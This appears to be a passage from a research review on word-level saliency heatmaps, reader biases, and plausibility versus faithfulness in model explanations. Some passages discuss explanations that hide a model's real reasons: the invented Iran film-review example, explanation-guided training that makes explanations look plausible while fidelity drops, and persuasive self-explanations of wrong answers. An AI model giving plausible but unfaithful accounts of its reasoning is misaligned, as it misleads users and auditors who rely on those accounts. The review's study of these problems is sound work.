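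The chosen reference word is 24.6 characters long, in a sentence of 4.1 words. Schuff and colleagues point out that fractional values are harmless in an imaginary word, but the length is a problem because they had removed words of 20 or more characters before fitting the regression. Its prediction for this word therefore extrapolates beyond the data. The random combinations covered lengths from 1 to 37 characters, so if the draws were even, nearly half of them were also 20 characters or longer. The reference word also has a saliency rank of 0.11, which is impossible in a sentence of about four words, where the lowest possible rank, that of the reddest word, is about 0.25.

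The English regression contains a combined effect of score and word length (p = 0.0001), so the error at 24.6 characters can differ between pale and red words. A bad reference would do limited damage if it shifted every word by the same amount, because the words would mostly keep their order. The median of random combinations also may not be typical of real reviews, which contain mostly short words. The overall rise of 1.11 units suggests that the reference was not neutral for these sentences.

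The last difficulty is that, even with perfect predictions, a corrected heatmap no longer displays the scores that the attribution method produced. Two words with the same score can get different reds, and a reader who takes the colours literally will conclude that they mattered differently to the model. Readers without the average bias are most at risk, because a correction based on the average can push their interpretation further from the original score.

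Correcting the colours creates a problem if the interface also shows exact values. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) presents a heatmap of a language model's uncertainty that shows a word's value when the reader hovers over it. If a designer added this feature to a corrected heatmap, it would have to show either the original score, which would contradict the colour, or the altered one.

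There is still a reasonable case for correcting the colours. People use heatmaps to learn which words mattered to a model, and a display that shows every score exactly does not serve that purpose if it leaves them with the wrong order of importance. Showing scores as shades of red is already a convention, so adjusting the shades is not obviously dishonest if the designer discloses it. In principle, correction can also account for influences that switching to bar charts cannot remove, such as experience during a session or a reader's own opinion of which words matter.

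Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that neither remedy worked for most of the other properties. They suspect that belief bias varies more from person to person than visual bias does, and propose estimating each reader's baseline and slope during use. The reader would have to rate some words before the correction could adapt.

A better correction would also have to account for neighbouring words, whose influence Jacovi and colleagues demonstrated only in 2023. The 2022 regression includes a word's rank in its sentence but not the colours of the words next to it. So when the algorithm makes "New" redder, it may change how people read "York" in a way the regression can't predict.

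### Do people want bars?

Judging by these ratings, bar charts are the safer remedy because they fix the most consistent bias without altering any score. But most later comparisons of text displays have measured how helpful people find them, and bar charts do badly on that measure.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study. A language model suggested a type, and the interface marked words in the abstract by their attention weights, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each word. The experts saw plain text, coloured backgrounds, text of varying darkness, or horizontal bars beneath the words, and rated how helpful the marked words were from 1 to 5.

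Bars scored lowest for all four types of study with reported averages. For systematic reviews, bars averaged 1.75 and coloured backgrounds 2.58. Participants also reported the most frustration with bars on a standard workload questionnaire, at 49.4 compared with 30.3 for coloured backgrounds and 27.8 for plain text. Carvallo and colleagues note that this contradicts a principle of visualisation research, which ranks length above colour because people judge length more precisely.

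The two studies are compatible, because people can dislike a display and still read it accurately. Carvallo and colleagues measured preference and workload, and did not test whether the experts read the importance of a word correctly. Their experts worked through whole abstracts, where a bar under every word creates far more clutter than it does in a review of at most 11 tokens. With five participants, one person who strongly dislikes bars can also shift the averages considerably. No display did well. The highest average helpfulness rating was around 3, while the experts rated the model's stated probability above 4.

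In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 28 clinical experts who judged explanations of a system that predicts psychosis risk from interviews. On a five-point scale for interpretability, bar plots of SHAP scores averaged 2.18 and heatmaps 2.50. These bar plots list influential words without their sentences, so the low rating is weak evidence about bars placed next to running text. The experts gave much higher ratings to explanations built on units larger than single words, averaging 4.25 for a summary based on the most influential sentence and 4.32 for a chart of symptoms with a written narrative.

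This preference is relevant to whether displays should show importance word by word at all, a question Jacovi and colleagues raised after finding the effects of neighbouring words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, went further by replacing highlighted words with explanations written by a language model. Their 166 participants rated the written explanations of a fake-review detector as more understandable and satisfying than highlighted words. However, fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so single words explain less in this task than in sentiment analysis.

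Villavicencio and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. They gave 192 participants difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw it as a word-level heatmap, a single bar for the whole answer, or a diagram of reasoning steps. The heatmap made people agree with the model more often, even though red marked the words the model was least sure of. No display reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the heatmap's format may not have caused the increase in agreement.

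## What the findings imply for explanations meant to be plausible

Any implications of these findings for plausible explanations are inferences, because Schuff and colleagues did not test explanations designed to look convincing. Two of the five researchers, Jacovi and Goldberg, had already argued for other reasons that plausibility is the wrong goal.

### The earlier argument against plausibility

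As Jacovi and Goldberg describe in their paper on highlights, researchers usually measure plausibility either by comparing the highlighted words with the words human annotators marked in the same text or by asking people what they think of the explanation. Neither method requires information about how the model reached its decision. A program that highlighted every emotional word in a film review, without using the model, would probably do well on both.

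Jacovi and Goldberg's main objection is that plausibility serves explainers who want to justify and persuade. People also explain things to learn, to check what someone else understands, to teach, or to assign blame. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it and has no interest in being persuaded that it was right, even if it was.

They illustrate the danger with an invented film review. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A system wrongly labels the review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label. The part of the system that selects highlights learned from human examples, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason to call a review negative. The system therefore highlights "disappointed", so a reader would think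 it had made an understandable mistake about that word and would not learn about the prejudice.

Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. This holds even without any intention to deceive on the classifier's part, because the developers chose to train the highlights on human examples and the reader ends up with a false belief.

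Their alternative is to have the model classify the full text first. A second component then selects words that lead the model to the same decision, so the highlight is at least real evidence for that decision. This prevents the word-selecting component from making a hidden decision, but it may not fix the Iran example, because the model would probably also reach a negative label from "disappointed" alone.

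### Why agreement is weak evidence of understanding

The user study suggests a different problem, which concerns what researchers can learn when readers agree with an explanation. The inference goes as follows:

1. Readers mix their own view of which words matter into their judgement of which words mattered to the model.
2. A plausible heatmap colours the words that readers already think matter.
3. So readers' agreement with a plausible heatmap is weak evidence that they have understood the model.

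Suppose that half of all readers go by the colours and half go by their own opinion. The table shows how often each group might give a high rating to a red word. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Red word | High ratings among readers who go by colour | High ratings among readers who go by opinion | Share of all high ratings that come from reading the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 90% | 10% | 90% |
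| "Great" | 95% | 85% | 53% |

A high rating for the full stop is good evidence that the reader used the heatmap, because few people would otherwise call a full stop important. A high rating for "Great" raises the probability that the reader used it only from 50% to 53%. Even readers who use the colours learn about the model only if the heatmap is faithful.

The claim about plausible heatmaps is almost true by definition, at least when researchers measure plausibility by how closely a heatmap matches the words people highlight. The inference therefore depends mostly on whether readers mix their own views into their interpretation of a heatmap.

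### Do readers mix in their own views?

The best statistical evidence is the effect of sentiment in the English study. Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than mildly positive words of the same colour (p = 0.0065). Schuff and colleagues explain this as attribute substitution, a known bias in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Here, people would be judging how much a word would matter to them, which is easier than judging how much it mattered to an unfamiliar model.

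This evidence is fairly weak. The effect was not significant under the strict correction for multiple tests, narrowly missed significance with integrated gradients (p = 0.063), and was not tested in German. The high German ratings for numbers and dates may also reflect readers' own views, but this is only a hypothesis.

The effect may still be real, because two limitations would tend to hide it. The integrated-gradients study had far fewer ratings, and Schuff and colleagues took each word's sentiment from a dictionary, which ignores context and so measures a reader's opinion only roughly.

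One rater commented that they didn't see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". This person clearly saw the colour but rated the full stop by their own judgment. Schuff and colleagues found many German comments that likewise mixed the rater's own estimate with the displayed importance.

Other raters went by the colour instead. One thought that the only word in a review should be important, but gave "best" a 2 because its colour was so light. Another considered "it" meaningless outside the phrase "care of it" and still gave it a 7. A third noted that the instructions linked redness to influence and that the word was "pretty red". So the comments support a modest version of the claim, that some readers sometimes put their own opinion above the colour.

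In experiments on logic, people tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, although the conclusion doesn't follow. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) applies the concept to explanations of language models, and Schuff and colleagues cite it for this. The parallel makes a similar effect likely when people read heatmaps, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is.

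### When doubting the display is reasonable

One could object that these readers did nothing wrong. It makes sense to doubt a thermometer that shows 60°C in a living room. Similarly, the participant who doubted the red full stop was right, because its colour was random.

Readers also have reason to doubt real heatmaps. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. There was nothing to learn, and the models performed no better than chance. If an attribution method still gives higher scores to certain tokens or positions over thousands of such sequences, the pattern can't reflect anything useful the model learned from the data.

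All six methods that Kamp and colleagues tested showed systematic preferences. With ModernBERT, the simplest gradient method strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients spread its choices more evenly over positions but favoured full stops over commas. The researchers measured how far each method's choices were from an even spread over the 20 positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sequences of full stops and commas, the simplest gradient method scored 0.66 and integrated gradients scored 0.16.

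These preferences depended on both the method and the model. On average, the preference for particular positions was the same or weaker with ModernBERT than with BERT, but the preference for particular tokens was stronger. A full stop may therefore be highlighted in red because of the combination of method and model, even if full stops never affected the model's decisions.

This is a good defence of readers who distrust a strange heatmap, but it doesn't explain the effect of word length. The coloured boxes explain that effect better than any sensible belief about long words does. If readers expected long words to matter more because they usually carry more meaning, that expectation should also have influenced them when they saw bar charts, but the bars removed the effect.

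The defence also doesn't affect the inference. A reader who sensibly relies on prior knowledge will agree with a plausible heatmap for the same reason a careless reader would, so the agreement will be equally uninformative.

### What people's ratings measure

When people rate explanations, their ratings may partly reflect layout and prior belief. If one method tends to give high scores to long, emotional words and another to short words and punctuation, readers may prefer the first even if the second is more faithful. Randomising the order of the heatmaps would help control for changes in how people respond during a session, and comparing words of similar length would help control for box size. To estimate the influence of prior belief, researchers could include heatmaps unrelated to the model and see how highly people rate them.

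Some accurate explanations will look wrong. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories, with 200,000 per category. The classifiers treated "problems" as a sign of a positive review and "fit" as a sign of a negative one. Both associations held in new reviews. Customers mention fit when a car part doesn't fit, but rarely praise a part for fitting. Removing "fit" from an explanation to make it more plausible would hide something true about both the classifier and the reviews.

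Qu and colleagues tried to explain such words instead. They divided 300 participants into six groups with different aids and asked which sentiment each puzzling word predicted. Participants who saw only a pie chart of positive and negative reviews containing the word could answer correctly, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Their opinion of the chart was therefore a poor guide to whether it had given them the right answer. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or typical phrases.

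Surprising highlights can also be useful warnings. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a user who trusts a model less after seeing it rely on punctuation. If a developer has trained the highlights to match people's expectations, users can lose this warning, because a bad model's heatmaps can look as reassuring as a good one's.

### Training explanations to look right

In explanation-guided learning, developers train a model to give explanations that match human ones. The usual form adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

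total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss is high when the model gives wrong answers, and the explanation loss is high when its explanation differs from what a person marked as relevant. λ sets how much the explanation loss counts. The hope is that a model with better explanations will also base its answers on better reasons.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this hope on image classifiers. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that matched the correct answer in up to 95% of training images. A model could then do well in training by using the square. The explanations were supposed to point to the clothing.

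Training the explanations directly increased the share of attributed importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average when the researchers broke the link between the shortcut and the answer. Methods that used the human markings to alter the training images improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The most successful of these also trained the model on images that showed only the clothing.

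Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity, their term for faithfulness, by altering the parts of an image that an explanation ranked as important and checking whether the model's output changed accordingly. Fidelity did not reliably rise with plausibility. In one case, a coloured square gave the model a strong shortcut, and the original explanations looked bad but correctly pointed to the square. After training with all the methods combined, the model was more accurate and relied more on the clothing, and its explanations were more plausible but had lower fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it had shifted the model's behaviour.

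This is the closest evidence on explanations optimised for plausibility, which Schuff and colleagues did not test. But it concerns images, and no readers took part. It shows that plausible explanations can stop reflecting the reasons for a model's output, but not how often people would notice.

### Testing readers against a right answer

Without correct ratings to compare with, Schuff and colleagues could not measure how often people are right about a model.

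Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found a way to test accuracy. They studied the step-by-step text that some language models write before answering, which many people read as a record of how the model reached its answer. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the removed one. They switched off random variation in the model's output so that only the removal could cause a change.

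They then showed 80 people 50 questions about how two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had solved school-level maths problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Only one of the four had changed the target when removed, and participants also saw how the changed version began. They chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer did not help, and neither did a technical background or experience with AI.

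One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although an earlier sentence that restates these facts looks like the obvious answer. The model could still read the distance in the original problem, so it probably didn't need the restatement.

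Agreement between participants was also a poor sign of accuracy. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Participants' accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 result is below chance, which suggests that people were following misleading cues and not just guessing. But with about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could have strongly affected these results.

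The test defines a right answer narrowly. If two sentences contain the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Removing a sentence may also change what the model writes next without affecting its final answer. Participants also had to work out how important each sentence was, because the text doesn't display this as a heatmap does. The study therefore can't show how accurately people read heatmaps, but it does show that people can find a text easy to follow, and agree about how it works, while being wrong about the model.

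### Persuasive prose and useful prose

Replacing heatmaps with written explanations makes the problem harder to detect. For their work on fake reviews, Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is genuine. The interviewees looked for details of personal experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and signs of the reviewer's intentions. The researchers then instructed a language model to write explanations based on those criteria.

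Explanations that use people's own criteria are designed to be plausible. People would probably prefer them whether or not they describe the classifier accurately, so the higher ratings for the written explanations are not evidence that those explanations were faithful.

Naveed and colleagues take this approach because, they argue, highlighted words often reflect statistical associations that readers don't recognise as reasons, and an explanation should help people reason about a case. Qu and colleagues report that participants in their earlier experiment ignored highlighted sentences when they couldn't see why the sentences mattered. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help people who ignore it. Naveed and colleagues also acknowledge that fluent text can persuade people too much without helping them understand.

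In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) review research in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They also criticise the usual ways of measuring plausibility. Comparing a model's explanation with one human explanation ignores differences between people. A doctor may notice an error in a medical explanation that convinces a layperson, and two people may give different but equally reasonable explanations for calling a message hate speech.

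They propose also judging these explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. This avoids rewarding an explanation just for sounding right, but it doesn't remove the need for faithfulness. Sun likewise treats usefulness, plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities that each need their own test. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, yet they also suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments rather than accounts of its reasoning.

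Whether both positions can be right depends on what the explanation is used for. A doctor can check the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis without knowing how the model arrived at it. But an auditor checking whether a model rejected an applicant because of their nationality needs to know what influenced the decision, and a good argument for the rejection would not show that.
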